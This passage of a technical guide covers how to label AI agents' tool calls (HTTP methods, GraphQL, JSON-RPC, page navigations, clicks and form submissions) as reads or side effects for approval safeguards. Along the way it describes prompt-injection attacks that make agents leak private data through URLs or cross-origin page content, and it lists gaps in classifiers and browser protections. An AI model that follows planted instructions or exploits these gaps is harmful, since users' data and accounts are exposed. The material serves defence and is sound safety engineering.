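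The alternative is to calculate the label for each call. The tool's flag is the starting value, and a rule can override it based on the call's arguments. For `http_request`, the rule might use the HTTP method and the address, and for a database tool, the type of SQL statement. EffectWorld's footprints already partly work this way, but MCP's annotations can't, because they are fixed parts of the tool's definition. In March 2026, a working group on annotations, with members from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among others, had on its agenda the question of whether some annotations should be set at runtime.

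Rules over arguments work only if the arguments determine the effect. A command-line argument is itself a program, and a short command can start a script whose contents the classifier doesn't receive. A browser tool's arguments can contain too little information. Neither the tool's flag nor a rule over its arguments can establish whether the click on "Continue" will make the site hold a room.

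## What the HTTP method and the interface description reveal

The simplest way to label an agent's `http_request` call is by its HTTP method alone, which is usually one of the arguments. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE count as reads, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE count as possible writes. This rule follows the HTTP standard's list of safe methods, needs no documentation, and works for any web request whose method the classifier can see before the request goes out.

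A builder can list the four reading methods and flag everything else as a possible write, or list the four writing methods and let everything else through. The two rules differ only for methods outside these eight. For example, the first flags MOVE, which relocates a file on servers that support remote editing, while the second misses it. The first also raises false alarms on methods such as PROPFIND, which only retrieves a file's properties, but the builder can add these to the reading list one at a time.

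The application doesn't always act on the method the agent sends. Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, mention two ways this can happen. Some servers accept a header called `X-HTTP-Method-Override`, which replaces the request's method with another, and an operator can configure a proxy to change the method before the request reaches the application. A classifier can check for the header and label the call side-effecting if either method may write, but it can't see the proxy's configuration.

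### How many operations the rule flags

*SequenceFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to 38,631 documented operations from eight public collections of API specifications, including those of Microsoft Graph, Google, GitHub and Stripe. Of these operations, 19,701 (51.0%) use potentially state-changing methods. The share varies little between collections, from 47.4% for Microsoft Graph to 59.7% for Google. Microsoft Graph supplies over two fifths of the operations, but this hardly affects the overall share, since the plain average of the eight percentages is 51.9%.

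Tan and colleagues used the figure to show why engineers should test how services recover when a failure follows a change of state. They call the count a "method-level approximation". Because the count is based on the rule, it can't be evidence for the rule. It treats a search sent by POST as potentially state-changing and a GET that deletes a page as safe.

The count is more useful as an estimate of the builder's work. A builder who relies on the HTTP method alone can let about half of the documented operations run unattended and has to examine the other half. The share of an agent's calls that the rule flags can differ from this, because an agent may call one operation many times. An agent that searches for rooms forty times and books once has used two operations, and the share of its calls that are flagged depends on which method the search uses.

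*From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025), a study of MCP servers, makes the same assumption. It labels an operation read-only if it uses GET, mutating if it uses POST, PUT or PATCH, and destructive if it uses DELETE. These labels suit the paper's purpose of finding out what kinds of operation MCP servers offer, but they aren't a reliable guide to whether an operation can be reversed. For example, charging a card by POST gets a milder label ("mutating") than deleting an unsent draft ("destructive").

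Their main result does help with tools that have no annotations. Of the 116 official MCP servers they examined, 88.6% got at least some of their functions from the vendor's existing web API. Of the servers they classed as built on such an API, 92% implemented their tools as bare wrappers around it. A builder who can read such a server's code can therefore often trace a tool to a single HTTP request and use the request's method as evidence of whether the tool only reads. For example, the `search_repositories` tool in GitHub's server sends a GET request to `/search/repositories`, which agrees with the tool's read-only flag.

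### Why reads travel by POST

A GET request has to put its search terms in the address. The IETF's specification of the QUERY method lists the problems this causes. An address may pass through several systems with different length limits, which the client usually doesn't know in advance. Some data is awkward to encode in an address, such as a search for rooms that have either a balcony or a sea view, with a different price limit for each. Addresses are also more likely than request bodies to end up in logs and bookmarks. Many developers therefore send searches by POST, with the terms in the body.

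Length is probably one of the rarer reasons for using POST instead of GET. Golinelli and colleagues captured 21,280 POST requests from popular websites and tried to rewrite them as URLs. They couldn't convert every request, but only 465 produced a query string longer than 8,192 bytes. The HTTP standard recommends that systems support URLs of at least 8,000 bytes, so most of the converted requests would have fitted.

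Some protocols send every operation as a POST request to one address and describe the operation in the request body, so the address and method are the same whether a call reads or changes something. A classifier that looks only at the method will give every call to such a service the same label.

The IETF points out that nobody can tell that a POST is a safe query without specific knowledge of the resource and the server. A builder can get some of that knowledge from the request body.

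### Looking inside the request

GraphQL is a language for requesting data or changes from a service. An operation that reads data is called a query, and one that makes a change is called a mutation. The draft specification for GraphQL over HTTP, GraphQL (2022), requires all servers to accept POST and prohibits them from requiring separate addresses for queries and mutations. A hotel search and a hotel booking can therefore be sent to the same address with the same method.

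The operation is in a field of the body called `query`, which, confusingly, can also hold a mutation. The specification's editors concede that `document` would have been a better name. The field can even hold several operations, and a second field, `operationName`, then selects the one to run:

```json
{
  "query": "query Rooms { freeRooms(nights: 2) { id price } } mutation Hold { holdRoom(id: 12) { expires } }",
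  "operationName": "Hold"
}
```

This request holds room 12, although the text in its `query` field begins with a search. A request with the same text and `operationName` set to "Rooms" would only search. A classifier that looks for the word "mutation" would wrongly flag the second request, as well as any search for mutations in a genetics database.

The reliable way to classify a GraphQL call is to parse its text with a GraphQL parser, find the operation the server will run, and read its type. If there is only one operation, the server runs it. An operation that starts with a brace and has no keyword is a query. If the text doesn't parse, or `operationName` matches nothing, the server shouldn't run anything, but the classifier should still label the call ambiguous because not every server follows the specification. Some services store operations in advance and let clients send an identifier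 instead of the text. The builder then needs a copy of the stored operations to look up the identifier.

The classifier should parse GET requests in the same way, because a server may run a mutation sent by GET even though the draft specification forbids this and requires an error response. The GraphQL extension of Responder, a Python web framework, ran any operation it received, including mutations sent by GET, until a developer wrote a fix. The fix parses the text, takes `operationName` into account and checks the type of the selected operation, as a classifier has to do.

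The keyword is better evidence than most descriptions because it is part of what the server executes. It isn't proof, though, since a programmer can write code that updates a record when it receives a certain query, just as a website can delete a page in response to a GET.

JSON-RPC, a format for calling functions on another machine, gives less help. The body has a field called `method`, which holds the name of a function and has nothing to do with the HTTP method. As Mastouri and colleagues note, MCP is itself a JSON-RPC interface, so an agent's call to a remote MCP server looks roughly like this:

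```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "search_rooms", "arguments": { "nights": 2 } }
}
```

The value `tools/call` is the same for every tool, whether it runs a search or makes a booking, so the classifier also has to read the tool's name. It can then use the tool's annotations.

In other JSON-RPC services, `method` holds an ordinary function name such as `getRooms` or `holdRoom`. The programmer can choose any name, whereas GraphQL's keywords have fixed meanings. A function called `getQuote` might only calculate a price, or it might also reserve the room at that price for an hour. The name is mainly useful for finding the function in the service's documentation. Without documentation, `deleteBooking` justifies the label side-effecting, but `getQuote` doesn't justify retrieval. JSON-RPC also lets a client send several calls in one list, and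 the list is side-effecting if any call in it is.

Two other protocols separate reads from changes more strictly. In OData, a standard for data services, functions must have no side effects and clients call them with GET, while actions may have side effects and clients call them with POST. SPARQL, a query language for linked data, allows queries with GET or POST but updates only with POST.

| Protocol | What to check | Reads | May write |
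|---|---|---|---|
| GraphQL | type of the selected operation | query | mutation |
| OData | whether the service defines a function or an action | function | action |
| SPARQL | whether the request contains a query or an update | query | update |
| JSON-RPC | function name, and for MCP the tool name | depends on the service | depends on the service |

The method rule classifies OData functions and actions correctly without parsing, but it labels every GraphQL or SPARQL read sent by POST as a possible write. Parsing the query corrects the label.

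### A method for searches with a body

The QUERY method, the safe counterpart of POST, makes parsing unnecessary for services that adopt it. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 10008, a Proposed Standard. According to InfoQ (2026), QUERY is the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010. If the booking site adopts it, the agent can send its dates and number of guests by QUERY, and the classifier can label the call as retrieval from the method alone. The builder only has to add QUERY to the list of reading methods.

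The definition again describes what the client asks for. The IETF lets a server create resources in response to a QUERY, such as a temporary address where the client can fetch the results again. Few builders will want to count this as a side effect, but QUERY guarantees no more about the server's behaviour than GET does.

A server can use the `Accept-Query` response header to indicate that an address supports QUERY requests and to list the query formats it accepts. After receiving this header, an agent's HTTP tool could send its searches by QUERY. A POST to the same address may still change something, because a site can accept searches by QUERY and bookings by POST at one address.

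Borisov points out in *IETF Standardizes HTTP QUERY as Proposed Standard* that servers, proxies, browsers and developer tools all have to add support for QUERY. Until they do, most searches with a body will continue to arrive as POST.

### One operation, two methods

The method rule is informative only if websites treat GET and POST differently. Golinelli and colleagues tested whether they do on the top 10,000 sites in the Tranco popularity ranking. An automated browser opened up to ten pages on each site without logging in, filled in forms with harmless values, clicked buttons and recorded the resulting POST requests. A second program then moved each request's parameters from the body to the URL and resent it as a GET. A response matching the original suggested that the site accepted the operation by either method.

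Many addresses return the same page whatever parameters they receive, so a match between the responses to the POST and the converted GET could easily be meaningless. The researchers therefore sent a control request, a GET to the same address with no parameters. They counted a request as interchangeable with high confidence only if the response to the converted GET matched the response to the POST and the response to the control did not.

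Two responses matched only if they had the same HTTP status code and a structural similarity of at least 0.95. For web pages, the program compared the sequence of HTML tags and ignored all text and attributes. For JSON data, it compared the names and nesting of the fields and ignored most values, but rejected a match if one response indicated success and the other failure.

| Converted GET matches the POST | Control matches the POST | Requests | Interpretation |
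|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1,228 (8.6%) | interchangeable with high confidence |
| yes | yes | 1,782 (12.5%) | unclear, since the parameters may have no effect |
| no | yes | 242 (1.7%) | not counted as interchangeable |
| no | no | 10,992 (77.2%) | no sign of interchangeability |

The 1,228 requests, out of 14,244 replayed, came from 407 sites. That is 4.1% of all the sites tested, but 14.9% of the 2,734 sites that had a POST the program could convert and replay. Without the control, the researchers would have counted 3,010 requests as interchangeable, but 59.2% of these also matched with no parameters at all.

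Golinelli and colleagues checked 60 of the results by hand. They agreed with the program on all 30 high-confidence matches they examined and on all 30 requests for which neither GET had matched. With so small a sample, the error rate among high-confidence matches could still be nearly 10%. But the total is conservative in other respects, because the program skipped unsupported formats, which accounted for over a quarter of the captured requests, and some of the 1,782 unclear cases may also be interchangeable.

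The behaviour often comes from the software developers use to build sites. In plain PHP, a script responds to any method unless the programmer checks which one was used, and a built-in variable combines the parameters from the address and the body. Spring and ASP.NET can behave similarly, depending on configuration. In Laravel, Flask and Rails, a developer has to deliberately allow both methods at an address.

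None of this proves that the 1,228 GET requests changed anything. Golinelli and colleagues acknowledge that an equal response does not prove a change of state. Many of the requests were probably searches, which can safely accept both methods. Even if a POST does write, the equivalent GET might return a similar page without writing. The comparison ignores text, so "Your room is on hold" and "Please choose a room" would match if the two pages had the same layout. A different response does not prove that a GET had no effect either, since a site might save a change and then return an error page, so the 77.2% may include GETs that changed something.

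The study shows that on hundreds of popular sites, the method doesn't reliably distinguish one operation from another. This matters most for an agent with a general-purpose HTTP tool, because the model composes the request itself and may use GET for something that the site's own form sends by POST. If the operation writes, a rule that treats GET as read-only will miss the side effect. A builder can reduce the risk by storing labels by address and operation, without the method. Once a POST to `/hold` is labeled side-effecting, a GET to `/hold` with the same parameters should get the same label.

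Some websites also use the method to decide which requests to check. Golinelli and colleagues found two sites where protection against forged requests worked for a POST request but not for the equivalent GET. They didn't establish whether those requests changed anything, but a safeguard for agents that examines only POST requests would likewise miss equivalent GET requests.

### How often "POST means write" is wrong

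Golinelli and colleagues also labelled the 21,280 captured POST requests by apparent purpose. Search or filtering was the largest group, with 5,104 requests (24.0%), followed by analytics and tracking (16.1%), general API calls (14.3%) and authentication (10.3%). The purpose of another 10.4% remained unknown.

A classifier that applies the rule to all of these requests will label every one side-effecting. If the searches only read, 5,104 of those labels are false alarms. If a system asked the user for approval each time, about a quarter of the interruptions would be for searches.

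The other groups could raise the number of unnecessary interruptions. A tracking request adds an entry to the site's records, so strictly speaking it has a side effect, but hardly any user would want to approve it. Also counting tracking requests as unnecessary interruptions raises the total to 8,525, or 40.1%. The general API calls and unknown requests, together another 24.7%, could be reads or writes.

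These percentages describe the researchers' sample and may be quite different for an agent's own calls. The labels come from a heuristic based on words in addresses, parameter names and responses, so an address containing "search" could belong to a function that saves a search to the user's account. The browser was logged out and never reached account pages. It also avoided buttons and requests whose wording suggested a destructive or state-changing action, and excluded file uploads. This filtering removed writes more often than reads, so the share of searches among all POST requests on these sites is probably below 24.0%. Pages also send many POST requests in the background as they load, without anyone submitting a form.

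An agent that compares hotels may send proportionally more searches than the sample contains, and one that fills in tax returns may send far fewer. A builder should measure the share on the agent's own traffic. Even if it were half as large as in the sample, one alarm in eight would be false, which is a lot for a user who has to answer each one.

No corresponding figure exists for missed side effects. Tan and colleagues assumed every GET was safe, and Golinelli and colleagues started from POST requests, so neither study shows how often an ordinary GET changes something, as when opening a link changes state. Missing a side effect is the more dangerous error, and the method rule can't detect it.

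### What the interface description adds

Many APIs come with an interface description, a machine-readable list of their operations, often in the OpenAPI format. Each entry gives an operation's method, address and parameters, and usually a sentence about its purpose. If the entry for `POST /rooms/search` has the description "Returns the free rooms for the given dates", a builder who trusts the provider can label the call as retrieval even though it uses POST.

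The description can also contain an explicit flag. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* define one called `x-openai-isConsequential` for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure and can connect to outside APIs. If the flag is true, ChatGPT asks the user before every call. If it is false, ChatGPT also offers an "always allow" button. If the flag is missing, ChatGPT falls back on the HTTP method and assumes false for GET and true for all other methods. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room.

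The flag will outlast the product OpenAI introduced it for. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, the standard retirement date for custom GPTs is 11 December 2026, and their connections to outside APIs don't carry over automatically to the plugins that replace them. But Microsoft uses the same flag for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with nearly the same defaults. Copilot normally offers "always allow" for GET but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE, and developers can override either default.

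Microsoft's examples show why a builder shouldn't treat the flag as a read/write label. One sets it to false for a POST that creates a reminder, so that the user can allow such calls permanently, even though Microsoft's general advice is to set it to true for any action with side effects. The other sets it to true for a GET that only lists reminders. The flag controls when Copilot has to ask the user, and a developer may decide that for reasons unrelated to side effects. The normalised record should store the flag in its own field.

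Copilot also prompts the user before it sends data to a plugin by GET, unless the user has already chosen "always allow". It shows the data it is about to send. This lets the user check outgoing data, which a read/write label would not do.

### Which evidence comes first

The operation name, the interface description and the method can disagree, and the more specific evidence should then take precedence:

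1. **Operation name.** Find the operation that the request will run. If the protocol defines it as a read or a write, as GraphQL does with queries and mutations, use that label.
2. **Interface description.** If the name has no fixed meaning, look it up in the description. If the body names no operation, look up the method and address.
3. **Bare method.** Use the method rule only if the first two steps give no answer.

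The operation name comes before the interface description because the description may be too coarse. For example, a GraphQL service may have one OpenAPI entry, `POST /graphql`, for all its operations, and no single flag on that entry can be right for both a search and a booking.

Like an MCP annotation, an unknown provider's description can be a reason to change a call's label from retrieval to side-effecting, but not the reverse. A GraphQL query on an unknown server calls for the same caution, because the server's code may do more than read.

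For a booking service that the operator trusts, the order gives these results:

| Request | Operation name | Interface description | Method alone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /graphql`, selecting `Rooms` | query | one entry for all operations | may write | retrieval |
| `GET /graphql`, selecting `Hold` | mutation | one entry for all operations | reads | side-effecting |
| `POST /rooms/search` | none | "Returns the free rooms" | may write | retrieval |
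| JSON-RPC call to `getQuote`, by POST | no fixed meaning | no entry | may write | ambiguous |
| `GET /offers?id=12` | none | no entry | reads | retrieval, on the method alone |

The last row has the weakest support, because its label is right only if the site follows the HTTP standard. A builder will usually have to accept the label anyway, because asking the user about every such request would make most web agents unusable. The record should at least show that the label came from the method alone, so that any later evidence about `/offers` can replace it.

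## Page navigation and following links

When an agent opens a hotel's page, its browser sends a GET request, so the method rule labels the call retrieval. That label is usually right, but opening some links immediately triggers an action. An address can also contain private data, which is sent with the request. A page can send further requests while it loads, and opening the same address may have more effects when the user is logged in. These problems need separate remedies, because a measure against one often doesn't prevent another.

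### Links that act when opened

On many sites, following an ordinary link can perform an action. A "Log out" link ends the user's session, so the agent's next calls fail or return a login page. An unsubscribe link may remove the user from a mailing list, and a confirmation link may activate an account. A one-time sign-in link logs in whoever opens it first and then stops working, so an agent that opens it just to see where it leads can leave the user unable to sign in with it.

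Following a link can delete data, as web developers learned in May 2005. Google had recently released Web Accelerator, a program that loaded the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Customers of the software company 37signals complained that their pages in its organiser, Backpack, were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise, explained that the program was in effect clicking every link on a page, including the ones that deleted things.

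A JavaScript "Are you sure?" prompt guarded the delete links, but the accelerator bypassed it. Such a prompt runs when someone clicks the link on the page, so software that requests the link's address directly never triggers it. An agent that passes the address to `open_page` bypasses the prompt in the same way, whereas an agent that clicks the link in a real browser will at least see it.

Readers of the post added their own cases. One couldn't use his webmail because the accelerator opened the sign-out link as soon as he signed in, and another lost sales leads from a company database. A third had built a system that locked a record when someone opened it for editing, so preloading the page would have locked everyone else out of the record. Nobody verified these comments, and some readers who tested the accelerator on their own pages couldn't reproduce the deletions. But 37signals was confident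 enough in its diagnosis to block the accelerator, as eWeek also reported.

Many commenters blamed 37signals, since the HTTP standard of the time said that GET requests should not take actions. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, replied that "SHOULD NOT" is defined in such documents to allow exceptions for good reasons. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued that many developers had considered a login a good enough reason, because search engines' crawlers never got past one. The current standard allows no such exceptions, but an agent will still meet sites that ignore it, and it often works behind a login, where developers once thought it was safe to let GET requests take actions.

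Spam filters caused similar trouble for mailing lists. A bulk email can have a `List-Unsubscribe` header with an address for leaving the list. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that spam filters often fetch every address in an email's headers and so unsubscribe people who never asked to leave. The sender can't tell from the request whether a filter or a person made it, so senders made the link open a confirmation page, which a person would complete and a filter would not. But this made leaving a list harder, and annoyed recipients can report the mail as junk instead.

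RFC 8058 moves unsubscribing to a POST request. The sender adds a second header, and if the user has consented, the mail program can then unsubscribe them by sending `List-Unsubscribe=One-Click` in a POST request to the unsubscribe address. A GET request to the same address is for unsubscribing manually.

If every sender followed this scheme, a classifier could treat the GET as a read. But Levine and Herkula left older uses of the header unchanged, so at some addresses a GET may still remove the user from the list immediately. Labeling both methods as side-effecting is safer, though it will cause some false alarms. Confirmation pages also protect less against an agent than against a spam filter, because an agent can read the page and press the button.

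### Private data in the address

Opening an address sends that address to the site, and sites commonly log it. This is how the planted hotel review could get the guest's passport number out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the agent writes nothing sensitive in the chat. The request may go out in the background when the agent loads an image or previews a link, so a filter that inspects only the agent's answers will miss the leak.

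A builder can't simply forbid personal details in URLs, because ordinary searches need them. OpenAI gives the example of a car search link that tells the search service the user lives in London, which the user probably wants it to know. Checking each URL for known secrets can also miss leaks, because an attacker can have the agent encode the data or split it across several requests.

OpenAI decided that limiting the agent to well-known sites was not enough on its own. Many reputable sites have links that redirect to other sites, so a check of the first domain can miss the real destination. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which people may learn to click through.

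Before an agent loads a web address, OpenAI checks whether that exact address was already public. An address that existed independently of the user's conversation is much less likely to contain the user's data. A crawler builds an index of addresses it finds on the open web, without access to any user's conversations or accounts. If the requested address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

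On the booking site, the index would probably contain `/hotels/harbour-view`, so the agent could open it unattended. It would not contain the same address with a passport number at the end. It might also lack `/search?from=12-june&nights=2&guests=3`, and an agent that compares hotels needs many such addresses. OpenAI applies the check to navigations in its Atlas browser and to searches and navigations in its Deep Research tool, and either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the request. For sites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them, the ChatGPT app asks the user to confirm every link. So most of the check's false alarms will come from searches and from sites outside the index.

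The check also catches some links that change something when opened, although OpenAI doesn't present it as a defence against them. A personal unsubscribe or sign-in link won't match because it contains a code that should never have appeared on the public web. But `/logout` is the same for everyone and may well be in the index, so a match doesn't justify labelling the call as retrieval. A match is evidence about outward data flow and belongs in that field of the normalised record.

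OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's review, calls the check a significant improvement but finds that small amounts of information can still leak that way.

### What one page load sends

A single call to `open_page` usually produces many requests. Suppose the user is logged in to the booking site and the agent opens a short link from the site's newsletter. The invented log below shows what the browser might send.

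| Request | Started by | What the server does | Counts as a side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /go?h=88` | the agent's call | adds one to a click counter, then redirects | no |
| `GET /hotels/harbour-view` | the redirect | returns the page | no |
| `GET /photos/88.jpg` | the page | returns a photo | no |
| `POST stats.example/collect` | a script | records the visit | no |
| `POST /rooms/search` | a script | returns the free rooms | no |
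| `POST /recently-viewed` | a script | adds the hotel to a list in the user's account | usually not |
| `POST /hold` | a script | holds the last free room for fifteen minutes | yes |

In the last column, a request counts as side-effecting if it changes something other than a record of the visit. Changes to the click counter and the analytics company's database don't count, because including such records would make almost every page load side-effecting.

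The list of recently viewed hotels is a borderline case. It records the visit, but the user can see it, and it may change what the site recommends later. A builder can ignore it for most purposes. It might matter to someone whose agent is booking a surprise holiday through a shared family account, though, so an operator can reasonably count requests that update the list as changes.

Even if the agent only asked for a page, holding the room counts as a change because other guests can no longer book it. The older HTTP standard, which readers quoted on Signal v. Noise, says that users can't be held accountable for side effects they didn't request. That is a sensible rule about blame, but a safeguard has to predict whether a request will change something.

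If even one request has a side effect that counts, the whole call is side-effecting. In this log, only the hold does, and the other six requests alone would have made the call a retrieval. Applying the method rule to each request wouldn't have singled out the hold, because the rule flags all four POSTs. If the script had sent the hold by GET, the rule would have flagged the other three POSTs and missed the hold.

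Requests that don't count towards the label can still send data to outside parties. An analytics script typically reports the address of the page it runs on, so a passport number in that address goes to the analytics company as well as to the booking site. The record should therefore list every outside party that receives data during the page load, including `stats.example`.

The log doesn't exist until the page has loaded, but the classifier has to decide before then. A log from an earlier visit helps if the site hasn't changed and responds the same way to both visits. For an unfamiliar page, the builder can have the browser intercept requests as they occur, let GETs and known reads through, and pause any other POST for a decision. Blocking all POSTs would be simpler, but on this page it would also remove the list of free rooms. Turning off scripts also prevents the hold, but it leaves many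 modern pages partly or wholly blank.

### The same address in a logged-in session

When a user logs in to a site, the browser stores a cookie and attaches it to later requests to identify the user. Suppose the booking site cancels a reservation when its owner opens `/bookings/4711/cancel`. An agent that opens this address in the owner's logged-in browser cancels the booking, but in a browser that isn't logged in, it only gets a login page. The two calls have the same name, arguments and HTTP method, so the label has to depend on the session too.

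Many agents work in this setting. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), agent mode in the Atlas browser lets ChatGPT click and type inside the user's own browser, with the same context and data. This helps the agent do tasks that need an account, but it also means the agent opens every link with the user's authority.

Logging in also changes what a read can expose. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents one site's pages from reading another's. An origin is roughly the part of an address up to the first single slash. If a hotel page embeds a frame from the user's bank, the hotel's scripts can't read the frame's contents, but an agent that reads the whole window may be able to.

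Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. In their example, a malicious page embeds a sensitive page from another site, and a planted instruction tells the agent to include the embedded page's contents in a summary and type the summary into a form. The form then submits itself, sending the summary to the attacker. They demonstrated the theft on Atlas in agent mode. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, they found the preconditions for the theft but did not demonstrate a complete attack.

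These experiments show what a successful injection could reach, but they don't measure how often injections succeed. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. The example also works only if the sensitive site lets other pages embed it and has lax cookie settings. Even so, it is a good reason to record whether a read happened in a logged-in session. Opening an unknown site is much riskier after the agent has read the user's bank statement than after it has read a public hotel page.

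### A procedure for labelling a navigation

The classifier should first check the path and parameters of the address. It should label the request side-effecting if they contain a word such as `logout`, `unsubscribe`, `confirm`, `delete` or `cancel`, or if a link from an email contains a long random code, which may identify the user or permit an action. A request to an address without these signs may still change something. One of Levine and Herkula's example addresses ends in `/unsubscribe/opaquepart`, but a sender could omit `unsubscribe`, and then nothing in the address would reveal its purpose. Matching words can also cause false alarms, since `/help/how-to-cancel` is only a help page. The builder can reduce them by matching whole path segments and keeping a list of exceptions.

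The same inspection should include a check for private data in the parameters, with any findings recorded separately. `/search?guests=3` discloses something the user wants to share with the site. An email address or document title sent to a site unrelated to the task is more suspicious.

How much weight to give these signs depends on where the address came from. If the user typed it, the user has at least chosen the destination. If the agent copied it unchanged from a public page, it probably contains nothing from the conversation, but the page's author may have chosen a link that changes something when opened. An address the model composed can contain anything the model has read, so it needs the strictest check for data being sent out. As in Agent-Sentry, the program that runs the agent should check where the address came from against the text the agent has read, rather than rely on the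 model's own report.

Redirects need the same treatment, so the builder should stop the HTTP tool from following them automatically and put each new address through the whole procedure before requesting it. For the newsletter link, this means checking `/go?h=88`, requesting it, and then checking `/hotels/harbour-view` before going on. A limit of perhaps ten steps prevents endless loops. The classifier should also recheck the method at each step, because a redirect can change it. Levine and Herkula forbid redirects in one-click unsubscribing partly because many browsers have turned redirected POSTs into GETs. Pages can also redirect by script. An HTTP tool that runs no scripts won't follow these redirects, but a browser will, so in a browser the check has to cover every navigation, not just the agent's calls.

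Finally, the agent should fetch the page without cookies whenever the task allows, for example in a separate browser profile that has never been used to log in. `/logout` then has no session to end, and `/bookings/4711/cancel` leads to a login page. The agent can do most of its hotel research this way and use the logged-in profile only for the booking.

Links that contain their own credentials still work without cookies. For example, Levine and Herkula forbid cookies and any other login data in one-click unsubscribe requests, which work because the URL identifies both the recipient and the list. Confirmation and sign-in links can work the same way, and a booking site may hold rooms for guests who have no account.

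Labeling a page fetch as retrieval is reasonable if the address has no warning signs, the agent sends no cookies and the page is public, provided the record notes these reasons. If the page needs a login, the builder needs to know that particular site or limit which sites the agent can use while logged in. Some builders may prefer to audit a tool such as `get_webpage` separately from ordinary reads and writes.

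### Chrome's limits by site

Chrome's designers have tried to set limits for whole sites instead of single calls. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins that the browser keeps for each session. The Gemini model may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. A separate component decides which origins are relevant to the task. It never receives web content, so text planted in a page can't directly cause it to add an origin. The browser hides frames from the model if their origin is on neither list.

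For a hotel booking, an agent might have read-only access to a travel guide and read-write access to the booking site. It could compare neighbourhoods in the guide but couldn't post a comment there. An agent taken over by a prompt injection still couldn't read the user's bank account, because the bank would be on neither the read-only nor the read-write list.

"Read-only" here describes what the agent may do on the page. It doesn't guarantee that the site's state stays the same. Opening `/logout` on the travel guide logs the user out without any clicking or typing, and the guide's scripts still send their requests. An address the agent opens could also carry data to a read-only origin, so Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, a rule similar to OpenAI's. Parker adds that if a page moves to a new origin by itself, the component that vets the agent's own navigations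 checks that move too. The agent also asks the user before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones.

The first version was simpler than this design, tracking only the read-writable origins. It is unclear whether Google has since added the read-only list. Berschadski (August 2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task and keeps it from acting on unrelated logged-in sites, but he mentioned no separate list for reading. A settings file from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, turns on checks for navigation between origins and a prompt for sensitive sites by default, but leaves confirmation for every new origin off. Google may set these options differently for actual users, so the file is only a rough guide to their browser. A builder should assume that Chrome enforces a boundary around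 the sites in a task, but should not assume that it distinguishes between reading and acting within that boundary.

The measures cover the four problems unevenly:

| Measure | Links that act when opened | Private data in the address | Requests sent during loading | Effects of a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect path and parameters | partly, if the wording is clear | partly, if the data is recognisable | open | open |
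| Trace where the address came from | partly, for links from untrusted text | partly, by singling out addresses the model wrote | open | open |
| Check every redirect | partly, but not the first request | partly, but not the first request | open, except for the redirects themselves | open |
| Fetch without cookies | partly, but not links with their own code | open | partly, but not holds for guests | covered |
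| OpenAI's link check | partly, for personal links | mostly covered | open | open |
| Chrome's limits by site | open on sites in the task | mostly covered by the rule on public addresses | open on sites in the task | partly, by excluding unrelated sites |

The measures in the table are weakest against requests sent while a page loads. All of them except leaving out cookies rely on checking the address or the site, which doesn't show what the page's scripts will do. To guard against these requests, a builder has to intercept them in the browser.

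## Clicks and form submissions

A click gives a classifier even less information than a web address does. The call might be `click(ref=17)`, where 17 is the browser tool's number for an element on the page, or `click(x=412, y=630)`, where the numbers are a point on the screen. Neither call includes an HTTP method or describes what the click does. The same call can open a menu, run a search or pay for a room.

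The builder first has to identify what the agent is about to click. If the agent picks an element by number, the tool can look up that element's type, text and attributes. If the agent picks a point on the page, the tool can get the element at that point from the browser. This should happen immediately before the click, because a banner that loads late can move "Pay now" to where "Back" used to be. If the element is a link, its address can go through the same checks as any other navigation. Buttons are harder to check because what a button sends depends on its form and the page's scripts.

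### How a browser sends a form

An HTML form is a group of fields with an address and a method for sending them. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, part of the standard that browsers follow, allows the methods `get`, `post` and `dialog`. The `dialog` method closes a dialog box without sending anything. If the method is missing or misspelt, the browser uses GET.

The clicked button's `formmethod` attribute can override the form's method, and its `formaction` attribute can override the address. An attribute can also link a button to a form it sits outside of, so the classifier should get the button's form from the browser instead of looking for the nearest one.

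A classifier can also misread a form's method. WHATWG warns that if a form contains a field named `method`, the script expression `form.method` returns that field instead of the form's method. The name clash may be accidental or deliberate. It is safer to read the attribute from the page's markup.

Even the correct method and address may not identify the operation. WHATWG gives the example of an essay form with the buttons "Submit essay", "Save essay" and "Cancel". All three send a POST to the same address, and the body includes the name of the clicked button, which the server uses to choose the operation. A classifier therefore has to take into account which button the agent clicked, and it can't treat a click on "Cancel" as sending nothing.

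Pressing Enter in a text field can also send a form, which WHATWG calls implicit submission. The browser acts as if the user had clicked the form's default button, normally the first submit button. If that button is disabled, the form isn't sent. A form without a submit button can still be sent this way if it has only one text field. A call such as `press("Enter")` therefore needs the same checks as a click on the default button.

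Scripts can make all these attributes irrelevant. A page's script can cancel the browser's own submission and send a different request, so a form with no `method` attribute, which defaults to GET, may send a POST. The record should distinguish an explicit `method="get"` from a missing method, just as it distinguishes a false MCP flag from a missing one, because an explicit `get` is some evidence of a read, while a missing method is almost no evidence if a script handles the form.

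### Typing can already save

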